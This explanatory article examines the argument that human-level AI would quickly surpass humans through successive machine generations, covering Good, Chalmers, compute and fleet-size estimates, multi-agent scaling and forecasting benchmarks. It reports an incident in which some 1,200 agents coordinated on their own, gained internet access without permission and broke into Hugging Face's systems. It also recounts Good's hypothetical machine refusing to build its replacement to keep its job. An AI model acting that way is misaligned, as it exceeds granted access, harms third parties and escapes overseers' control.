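# Would human-level AI rapidly surpass humans? The argument from successive generations of machines

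## What does the argument claim?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems take over building better AI systems and years of progress happen in months or less. The usual argument that this could happen starts with a machine about as capable as an ordinary person. Such a machine would already outperform people at most work, because its owners could copy it, speed it up and give it a near-perfect memory. Machines of this kind would help build a better generation, which would help build a better one still, and people would soon be far behind.

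The British statistician I. J. Good published an early version of the argument in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture for IBM. For the next half-century, people discussed the idea mainly on internet forums, in popular books and in workshops outside the universities, as the philosopher David Chalmers observed in *The Singularity* (2010). It has since become central to the field. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, urged governments to prepare for one. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

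Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI reaches human level: someone builds a general-purpose system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks.
2. A human-level machine has advantages that no person has.
3. Designing AI is one of the tasks it can do.
4. Each generation of AI designs a better one.
5. The steps are large enough, and follow each other quickly enough, to leave people far behind within a short time.

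Different evidence bears on each step. Giving people and machines the same tests can settle the first. The second is a matter of engineering and cost. The third depends on how well machines perform on real AI research, which a good score on general tests does not guarantee. The last two concern a whole sequence of machines, so establishing them requires measuring how much each generation adds and how long it takes to arrive.

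### Good's "explosion"

Near the end of a 1959 lecture mostly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, Good imagined a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, and supposed that its owners had it design a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur," Good wrote, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He did not say what "good enough" meant. He expected the change to be abrupt because he thought a mechanical brain would be of little use until it came near some "critical size". Instead, AI systems became useful long before they matched a person in every area. Good partly foresaw this, as he valued work on ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

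The better-known statement came six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would be better at it than its own designers. It could therefore design something better than itself, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

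Given the definition, the first improvement is hard to dispute, but Good's "unquestionably" depends on further assumptions. The machines' design ability must grow at least as fast as the difficulty of designing the next one. Design must also be most of the job, with chips, money and testing following without much delay. Somebody must also want to build the next machine. Good considered a science-fiction machine that refused to build its replacement for fear of losing its job, and he answered that it could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Finally, no step in the deduction mentions time, so a world in which each machine took thirty years to produce a slightly better one would satisfy all of them.

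The famous sentence also starts above human level, with a machine that already outperforms everyone. Good had a separate, weaker argument for how human-level machines would lead to that one. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since there are easier ways to make human brains. Good agreed that it would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price. The argument from human level to explosion needs this step as well as the one he called unquestionable, so it can be no more certain than "fairly probable". He also put the odds of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century at better than even. That forecast failed, which counts against his estimate of when the first such machine would arrive but leaves open what would follow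 from it.

Researchers now call the loop recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, although the name suggests one program rewriting its own code. The loop's defining feature is that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for making the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) writes out the sequence that Good left implicit, in which a first AI creates a second and the second creates a third. Ord allows that the sequence may explode, speed up progress by some multiple, or fizzle out. Good's wording rules out the last two outcomes, but he gives no argument for doing so.

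### Chalmers's version

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise is qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters".

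Chalmers based the step from AI to AI+ on an "extendible method", meaning a way of making intelligent systems that is easy to improve and that produces more intelligent systems when improved. Human reproduction is not extendible, because parents cannot have a more intelligent child by reproducing more skilfully. Copying a brain in software may not be extendible either, since past a certain point a more exact copy would not be more intelligent. Machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities from data, looks extendible because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading models all come from machine learning, so this part of the argument is stronger now than it was in 2010. It also requires less of the machine than Good's version does, because human researchers can extend the method and the human-level machine need not design anything.

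Good's loop applies only to the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers set it out as a mathematical induction. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some ratio, and every system can create a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, then the sequence eventually passes any given level of intelligence. With a ratio of 1.1, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. The argument depends on the ratio not shrinking, an assumption that Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. If the gains instead ran 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent.

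Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include war, a ban, and reluctance among people or machines. The definition is deliberately narrow. If anything that prevented an explosion counted as a defeater, the claim "absent defeaters, there will be an explosion" would be nearly empty. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacle. His treatment of shortages is less satisfactory, because he listed limited resources among the defeaters while admitting that they might equally show that the capacity was never there. A lack of computing power could then make his prediction false without formally refuting his argument.

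He also concluded that the argument does not depend on a single quantity called intelligence. It requires some capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming skill, and a link between that capacity and the abilities people care about. If the link is weak, programming skill could grow explosively while other abilities, such as settling social problems, hardly improved.

The table sorts the main objections by the premise they attack, including some that Chalmers did not raise.

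| Objection | Premise it attacks | What happens if the objection is right |
|---|---|---|
| The brain does something that no machine can reproduce | 1: AI reaches human level | No human-level AI |
| A human-level machine adds no more than one extra person would | 2: it has advantages no person has | Machines join the workforce without transforming it |
| A mind of average ability cannot do AI research | 3: it can design AI | The loop waits for a more capable machine |
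| Human intelligence is near a ceiling, or nobody can extend the method | 4: each generation designs a better one | Machines stall near the human level |
| Each gain makes possible a smaller one | 4 and 5 | Progress continues and fades |
| Experiments, training and factories take time | 5: the steps are quick | Machines overtake people slowly |
| Skill at designing AI does not bring other skills with it | 5: machines leave people far behind | Machines pull ahead in some fields only |
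| Disaster, reluctance or prohibition | None: it is a defeater | The capacity exists and goes unused |

### What counts as human level, and as superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As a guide, it suggests comparing the system with tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence should reliably do better, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because a group with unlimited technology could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem. This standard is much higher than Good's,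 because a machine could outperform every individual human, and so count as ultraintelligent, but still do worse than a large company.

"Median on most tasks" means that the machine is compared with people separately on each task, such as translation, mental arithmetic or planning a journey. A system that meets this definition would not resemble an average person, because no real person is at the median on every task. Most people are good at a few things, poor at others and unable even to begin the many they never learned. The definition also sets a minimum but no maximum. Current models are already superhuman in many respects, so a system that brings its weak points up to the median will, as Genewein and colleagues note, be superhuman on many tasks from the start. And because the definition requires only "most" tasks, the same system may fail at something that any adult can do.

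The definition of AGI also depends on whose median is used. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the "Competent" level in an earlier, widely used scheme, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that this level means at least the 50th percentile of *skilled* adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard. These differences matter most for premise 3. The median skilled programmer can write a working program, but the median adult cannot, let alone improve an AI system. A machine could therefore qualify as AGI by the standard of all adults and contribute nothing to AI research.

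AI could also become good at AI research before it reaches human level in general, which looks closer to what has happened. Chalmers remarked that the recursive path could in principle begin below human level, with any system able to improve itself or design a better one. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, although those systems still fail completely at some tasks. The second half of the argument therefore depends more on when AI becomes good at AI research than on when it counts as AGI.

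### What "better" means: the kinds of compute

The later premises depend on computing power, or compute. Training compute is used to make a model. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, so it limits how many copies can work at once and how fast. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, for example by training small trial models. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. If researchers reach the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute therefore grows about elevenfold a year, which they round down to ten.

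*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which a generation may be "better". It may be more capable, meaning that it can do a larger share of the tasks that make up AI research, or more efficient, meaning that it does more research on the same chips, as if there were more researchers. Good had only capability in mind. Several recent mathematical models describe only efficiency, and Ord objects that they show an efficiency explosion, in which AI labour becomes enormously plentiful while each worker stays as clever as before.

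### Three separate questions

People who disagree about the argument are often answering different questions. One question is whether AI will surpass humans at all, which does not depend on the loop. Genewein and colleagues list four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more scale, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI systems, and recursive improvement. Any of the first three could lead there at a steady pace, if AI does not hit a ceiling first. Someone who rejects premise 5 can therefore still expect machines to outperform every human organisation eventually.

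Whether progress will accelerate is a separate question, and the cause of any acceleration matters. AI companies have been adding chips and researchers every year, and progress that accelerates for that reason could stop accelerating when the money for them runs out. A stronger claim is that acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep getting faster even with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers. We would expect AI to write a rising share of code early in such a process, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is right that greater AI participation does not by itself show that the process is under way.

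Chan and colleagues make speed part of their definition of an intelligence explosion, which is years of advances compressed into months or less. This is the most useful sense of the term because one can measure it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) instead defines it by exponential growth in capabilities, but exponential growth can be slow, as when a quantity doubles every fifty years. Some economists reserve the term for a finite-time singularity, meaning growth that would, according to a formula, reach infinity on a definite date. Chan and colleagues' definition requires neither infinite growth nor endless acceleration. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then never rose again, five years of progress at the old rate would still take only six months.

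## Why would a machine of average human intelligence outperform most people?

A machine that only matches the median person on each task could do far more work than that person because it is software. Its owners can move it to faster chips, run it through the night and start more copies whenever they have spare computers. None of this requires a more intelligent machine, so premise 2 could hold even if AI research stopped when the first human-level system arrived.

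Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, sorted these advantages into better hardware, self-improvement, co-operation between copies, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. Muehlhauser and Salamon gave a similar list the same year in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Both lists were based on reasoning about hypothetical machines. Genewein and colleagues, who could study large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), later listed six advantages that grow as computers become more powerful.

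### Six advantages of being software

Language models read much faster than people do. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs more than five hours for an 80,000-word novel, while current models process several books in seconds. The chips can process all the words of an input in parallel, although the model still writes its answer one piece at a time. Genewein and colleagues cite a doubt about this advantage from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. He suggests that people take in so little information that they have to build compact mental models of the world to make sense of it, whereas a machine that can take in everything may not need such models and so may never form them. Training on human writing seems to have given machines many human abstractions anyway, but nobody knows whether that is enough.

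Computing power can also speed up thinking. A faster processor runs the same steps in less time, and Sotala noted that even a 10 percent edge in speed gives more than an extra month of thinking per year. Adding more processors helps less, because some steps have to wait for others. By Amdahl's law, if *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of a job, it runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as on one. When they can share 90 percent of the job, a hundred processors make it run about nine times as fast, and the speedup can never exceed ten times, however many are added. The spare processors can still consider more options or check the answer.

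An owner can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that a future fleet of automated researchers could go from about 5 times human speed to about 100 times if its owner ran only a million of them. The extra speed matters for work in which each step depends on the last, because adding workers helps little there.

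A language model's working memory is its context, the text it can draw on while it produces an answer. People can hold only a handful of new items in mind, whereas a context can hold whole books. Models also memorise large parts of the internet during training. But "perfect memory" is too strong a description of current systems, because a model can misremember what it learned in training. Its internal settings also normally don't change after training, so it learns nothing lasting from a day's work unless something saves notes for it. Genewein and colleagues count near-unlimited context and continual learning among the ingredients that researchers are still trying to add. A system without them would probably be worse than the median person at learning a new job, and so might not count as AGI.

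An AI's program is separate from the computer it runs on, so its owners can upgrade it by moving it to a better computer. They can also pause it, move it and resume it later, and it can outlast any machine it has run on. The brain may keep one advantage, since analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation.

Exact copying is probably the machine's most important advantage. A person takes two or three decades to become productive, and Sotala cited a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising an American child to age 18. Another copy of a trained AI costs only as much as the hardware to run it. The copy has the original's memories as well as its code, so, as Aschenbrenner pointed out, a company could teach one system its procedures and then replicate it instead of training each recruit.

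Copies can also keep learning from each other. The simplest way is to store a record of what one copy did and train the others on it, although a record of another agent's decisions does not always contain enough information to learn which actions caused which results. Copies of the same model can share what they learn more directly. Each calculates how its internal settings should change based on its own experience, and all of them then adopt the average change. A thousand copies could spend the day on different jobs, and every copy could learn something from each job.

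Sotala thought that copying would depend on having plenty of hardware, and that most of the advantages unrelated to hardware would depend on how easy a digital mind is to modify. Developers can modify today's models by retraining them, but do not understand them well enough to install a single skill the way one installs a program.

### How many copies could run?

How far these advantages go depends on the number of copies that existing computers could run. Chan and colleagues estimated it for a single company, with a method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025). (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.) The method counts tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 ×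 10⁵ tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues took this as the equivalent of one researcher's working day. So:

10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The machines would do as much work in a day as 20 million people do in eight hours. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million people. By comparison, the leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

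The weakest number in the calculation is the half-million tokens, which comes from 2024 models. Newer models may use many more tokens on the same task. A model that writes half a million tokens in eight hours can also achieve much less than a person would in a day of work, or more. Other ways of counting give different answers. Aschenbrenner assumed that people think at about 100 tokens a minute. Epoch AI put human thinking at 380 words a minute, and also looked at how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, used on software tasks that take people an hour. The table divides the same 10¹³ tokens by each of these figures.

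| What counts as a day's work | Tokens per working day | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought at 100 tokens a minute | 48,000 | about 210 million |
| Human thought at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | about 42 million |
| Models of 2024 on AI research tasks | 500,000 | 20 million |
| GPT-5 on software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million | 1.3 to 12.5 million |
| As in the third row, but each token costs 100 times as much to produce | equivalent to 50 million | 200,000 |

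Chan and colleagues explicitly assume that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems. The last row shows that if it cost 100 times more, the 20 million workers would shrink to 200,000, or to between 20,000 and 2 million with the tenfold error included. The low end is only about twice the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI put at roughly 10,000 people. An older method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the brain's (10¹⁵ operations a second), gives a similar figure of about 100,000 workers.

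Epoch AI's own central estimate was 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It applies only to tasks that AI can already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. The estimates by Chan and colleagues and by Epoch AI also count all the capacity OpenAI uses to serve its customers, so a company that devoted all of that capacity to its own research would have none left for customers.

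AI is already much cheaper than people on the tasks it can do. Epoch AI estimated that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 when a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 when GPT-5 does. A machine no better than the engineer would therefore outperform the engineer per dollar, though a hundredfold rise in its running cost would reverse that.

Supply has grown since the 2025 estimate. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that AI chips' capacity to run agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew much faster than their raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need to estimate that two more years of chip production would be enough to run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best current models, or billions on cheaper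 ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the upper bound as nearly 2 billion. These figures are for the whole industry, which could reach them later if data centre construction is delayed.

### How fast the fleet grows

Suppose a company can run only 200,000 workers when the first human-level machine arrives, as in the pessimistic case. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3, which together give roughly tenfold growth (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25). At that rate the company would have 2 million workers after a year and 20 million after two, though none would be more intelligent than the first. If running costs were a hundred times higher than expected, the outcome would be delayed by only about two years. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply the number of systems by 10 billion, so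 for each AI system that can run today there could be more systems than there are people.

The threefold gain in efficiency comes from studies of training, but the size of a fleet depends on the cost of running a finished model. Genewein and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that efficiency in running models also improves about threefold a year. The hardware figures may be a little high. They imply that physical compute grows 3.75-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5), but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With the lower figure, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, and the hundredfold gap closes in about two years and four months.

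Spending growth is the factor most likely to slow, since spending cannot outgrow the economy forever. Even without it, Genewein and colleagues expect the compute cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and slightly under $1,000 in ten, and a hundredfold gap would close in a little over three years.

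These rates all apply only if owners keep running the same model. So far they have put much of the gain into larger models instead, and Genewein and colleagues expect the pressure to do so to continue wherever AI systems compete with each other. In cyber-defence, for instance, a cheap old model is little use against an attacker with an expensive new one. Research would also use some of the chips. An owner could therefore expand its fleet tenfold each year, but the actual fleet would probably grow more slowly.

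### Do many average workers add up to superior work?

The world's largest employer has 2.1 million employees, so an organisation of 20 million workers would be enormous. How impressive its results would be depends on the work. For example, nobody tries to prove a theorem by hiring a million people of roughly average ability, although billions of such people exist.

When work divides into separate pieces, a large group of average workers can outperform a single excellent one. Ten thousand average translators can translate ten thousand documents in the time that one excellent translator needs for one. Much office work divides this way, so the machines' advantage in it follows almost directly from the calculations above.

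Having many workers also helps when good answers are rare but easy to recognise. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, at least one of *N* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is 1 percent, 500 attempts have a more than 99 percent chance of producing at least one success. Someone still has to pick out the good answers from the bad ones, so the method suits computer programs that can be tested and proofs that a machine can verify. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. The search has produced faster algorithms for multiplying matrices.

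More attempts do not help, however, if a problem is beyond the worker altogether, because *p* is then zero. Genewein and colleagues also point out that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, because the number of possibilities grows too quickly. Most of the gains have come from better judgement about where to look, which adding more searchers does not provide.

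Chan and colleagues accept that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. This counts against premise 2, at least for research. But it also makes premise 5 more plausible, because if talent matters more than headcount, a somewhat more capable generation adds more than we would estimate from headcount.

Academic research suggests that a large number of trained researchers can still contribute little to progress. Aschenbrenner reports an objection from a friend, James Bradbury, who observed that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, while perhaps a thousand people inside the leading companies are responsible for most progress on the most advanced models. Bradbury thought this was because academics lacked computing power. Aschenbrenner replied that most of them had been working on other things and lacked the know-how that the companies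 had accumulated. Automated researchers inside a company would at least share its know-how, since every copy would start with whatever the original had learned.

The most promising reply to the objection about mediocre workers is specialisation. An average person with twenty years of practice in one trade is much better at it than one without, but nobody has time to practise a hundred trades. An AI could train on many lifetimes of simulated or recorded experience in a single speciality, and its owner could then copy it as often as needed. The copies would be average only in their starting ability. Genewein and colleagues caution that specialisation in today's AI teams is often superficial, and may amount to giving the same general model different instructions. Such teams often gain from working in parallel rather than from dividing expertise.

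### Shared mistakes

A group of people can be more reliable than any of its members because their errors partly cancel out. Suppose each member answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time. If 101 members answer independently and the group goes with the majority, it is right about 98 percent of the time. But 101 identical copies with identical information would all give the same answer, so the group would be right only 60 percent of the time.

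Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes, because a model's output involves some randomness and each copy may have read different things. For averaged numerical estimates, if the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ, then *N* copies are worth *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6, a thousand are worth 4.98, and no number of copies is worth more than five.

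*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to measure this in practice. The title refers to Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope as their team grows. The method uses a small trial to estimate how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. That number keeps rising with team size if β, one of the method's two parameters, is above zero, but reaches a ceiling if β is close to zero, as in the example with a correlation of 0.2.

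Mixing different agents helps up to a point. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found diminishing returns from adding agents to both uniform and mixed teams, although the mixed teams levelled off later. Only variety among correct lines of reasoning reliably helped. The agents in the study voted or debated, so the results are less relevant to teams that divide up a project.

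Copies can average their learning directly only while they remain copies of the same model. An owner who replaces them with a mixed group therefore gets more independent opinions but loses the fastest way of sharing experience. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much more intelligent a group of identical models, perhaps with different instructions, can become than its members.

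### The cost of working together

Large human organisations put a great deal of effort into keeping their members informed and stopping them from working against each other. The number of possible pairs of members grows roughly with the square of the group's size, from 45 pairs among ten workers to 499,500 among a thousand. People also have their own interests. Sotala drew on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that members of a large group have a reason to let others do the work, because each person's contribution makes so little difference.

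Copies of one AI might avoid much of the difficulty people have in working together. Sotala suggested that minds with the same goals and no self-interest could co-operate without enforcement, and that similar minds would misunderstand each other less. Genewein and colleagues add that an AI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee, which would remove the need for many layers of management. A person or program would still have to divide the work and combine the results, and how far research can be divided is a separate question.

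Some evidence suggests that large numbers of agents can organise themselves. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Although nobody had designed an organisation for them, the agents co-ordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that co-ordination at this scale is possible, but it is a single case and does not measure how much each extra agent contributed.

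Controlled experiments have used much smaller teams, and their results are mixed. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Jialing Li (2026) built each team from a single model, to rule out the effect of differences between models, and had the agents work in sequence. The best number of agents depended on the type of task, and larger teams could do worse. Li attributed the decline mainly to the overhead of co-ordination, because the agents' difficulty with long texts could not fully explain it. The same tendency appeared when the agents debated instead of working in sequence.

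*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared four designs, from a single agent to a team of seven, on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. More complex designs raised accuracy while costs grew roughly in proportion, but accuracy peaked at an intermediate design. A bigger problem was that every design was consistent from run to run on fewer than half of the tasks it solved. An employer would notice such inconsistency in a human worker, and making more copies of the machine would not fix it unless something checked the results.

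Experience can make up for having a smaller team. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents on 16 research tasks, with a memory system that let them learn from earlier tasks. Larger teams generally did better, but with one model, three agents outperformed five. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the team of five overtook the team of seven after about the fifth task.

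These experiments provide little evidence about what a million agents could do, because they used at most seven where the number is known, and much better models have since replaced some of those tested. Still, people do not usually consider a human team of seven too large to manage, so it is a bad sign that the gains could run out so early.

Model quality mattered more consistently than team size. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 260 configurations of single agents and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, with the same tools, instructions and compute. Average performance rose with the intelligence of the underlying model in every arrangement, whereas co-ordination that did not suit the task made results worse. Li and *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* both found that teamwork helped only when the underlying model was capable enough. A human-level machine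 would presumably meet that condition, since average people can work in teams, but its owner would still have good reason to have the fleet work on a better model.

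## How quickly do machines pass the human range, and do they pass it on every task?

The owner of a large AI fleet gains most from a better model if a small improvement turns average AI workers into outstanding ones. This happens only if average and outstanding people are close together on the scale of machine ability. AI took decades to cross the range of human ability in some fields and only a few years in others. At the end of 2026, it had not yet crossed that range in much professional work.

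### Is the human range narrow?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2008 that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they mostly compare themselves with each other, putting a dull person at one end and Einstein at the other. On a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and minds that nobody has built yet, the two would be almost at the same point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If they are right, an AI that improves at a steady rate will seem to improve suddenly. It will spend a long time below every human, then go quickly from dull to brilliant and keep improving.

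The argument relies on biology: human brains all have much the same size and structure, whereas a chimpanzee's brain is about a third as large, so whatever made Einstein exceptional was a small variation on a common design. But engineers do not build AI by varying a brain, and a small anatomical difference could take a lot of computing power or many new ideas to reproduce.

AISafety.info, an educational website, says more cautiously that the human range may be a small part of the possible range, and that if so, AI would probably pass through it quickly. Its examples are chess and Go, in which machines went from matching the best players to being far stronger within years. But this happened after machines had reached the top of the human range. The claim about a dull person and a genius is about the time from the bottom of the range to the top, which was much longer in both games.

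### How long the crossings took

The research group AI Impacts (2020) collected histories of how long machines took to cross the human range on several tasks. Chess took the longest. According to the group's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), machines played at the level of a human beginner almost as soon as they could play at all, then took about 49 years to become superhuman.

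The chess ratings also show how wide a human range can be. They run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the highest any person has reached. Under the Elo system used for these ratings, every 400 points of difference multiply the stronger player's odds by ten, so a gap of 2,082 points corresponds to odds of about 160,000 to 1 (10 to the power 2,082/400). Machines improved gradually over the 49 years, gaining an average of about 42 points a year.

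Draughts and Go took somewhat less time. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) puts the crossing at about 38 years, ending in 1994, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts it at more than 30 years, ending in 2017. The last column of the table shows how long machines then took to get from superhuman play to the best play recorded by 2020.

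| Field | Range crossed | Years to cross it | Further years to the best machine play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | about 49 | about 11 |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | about 38 (at least 33) | 13, ending in perfect play |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | more than 30 | 3 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner to high professional | about 20 | not applicable |
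| ImageNet (recognising images) | Untrained to trained person | 3 | not applicable |

In the table, machines crossed the human range quickly only on ImageNet, where the range is narrowest, since one person can get from the bottom to the top with practice. In the other four fields, the crossing took at least two decades. These cases are strong evidence against the idea that machines always cross the human range quickly.

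However, the time a crossing takes depends on the pace of progress as well as the width of the range. If crossing a range requires computing power to grow by a factor of *G*, and it grows by a factor of *g* each year, the crossing takes log *G* / log *g* years. If the computers that played chess doubled in power every two years, a common rule of thumb for that era, they became about 24 million times more powerful in 49 years. Effective compute now grows roughly tenfold a year, and at that rate a 24-million-fold increase takes 7.4 years. Better algorithms also helped the chess programs, so the true factor was larger, but even a factor a thousand times larger would add only three years.

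The calculation is crude, because extra computing power does not improve skill by the same amount in every field, but it does show that a fast crossing today is weak evidence that the human range is narrow. The width of the range matters for the argument from successive generations because machines will cross a narrow range quickly even after growth in compute slows down. If the range is wide and they are crossing it quickly only because investment is growing so fast, a slowdown could leave them in the middle of it for years.

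### Two recent crossings

In October 2021 OpenAI reported that its best system had scored 55 percent on a set of school math word problems, while a small group of children aged 9 to 12 had scored 60 percent. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and came within a point of a gold medal. A year later systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and reached the gold-medal standard.

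Research mathematics followed soon afterwards. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. When it appeared in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2 percent of it. In 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 98 percent on Tier 4, a later and harder set, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

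By November 2026 AI had also proved one half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics and is one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the written proof runs to 1,147 pages and that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The other half is still open.

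Forecasting shows how abruptly machines can cross the last part of the human range. Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, or bots, on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average lead per question, so a negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
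|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Over the first four seasons the bots seemed to be falling behind, but a little over a year later the difference had almost disappeared. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one in about 94 percent of such comparisons.

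The best human forecasters still have a small advantage over the bots. Wilson also ranked people and bots individually, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Pooling all 274 bots gave a score of −12.08, far worse than the ten best bots achieved, so the larger number of forecasters did not make up for the weaker ones.

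In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) reports that he has changed his mind since writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. (He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.) He also cites a July announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI was statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Progress can be even faster in games. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that leading models had trouble winning at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, but six months later won more than 90 percent of runs at its base difficulty.

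Earlier machines that passed the human range were each built for one task, so a chess program could not play draughts. The same general models now prove theorems, write software and predict elections. Improving one of them can therefore raise its performance in many fields at once, though not equally in all of them. This breadth makes recent history a better guide to the next few years than the history of chess.

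### Where the best models still fall short

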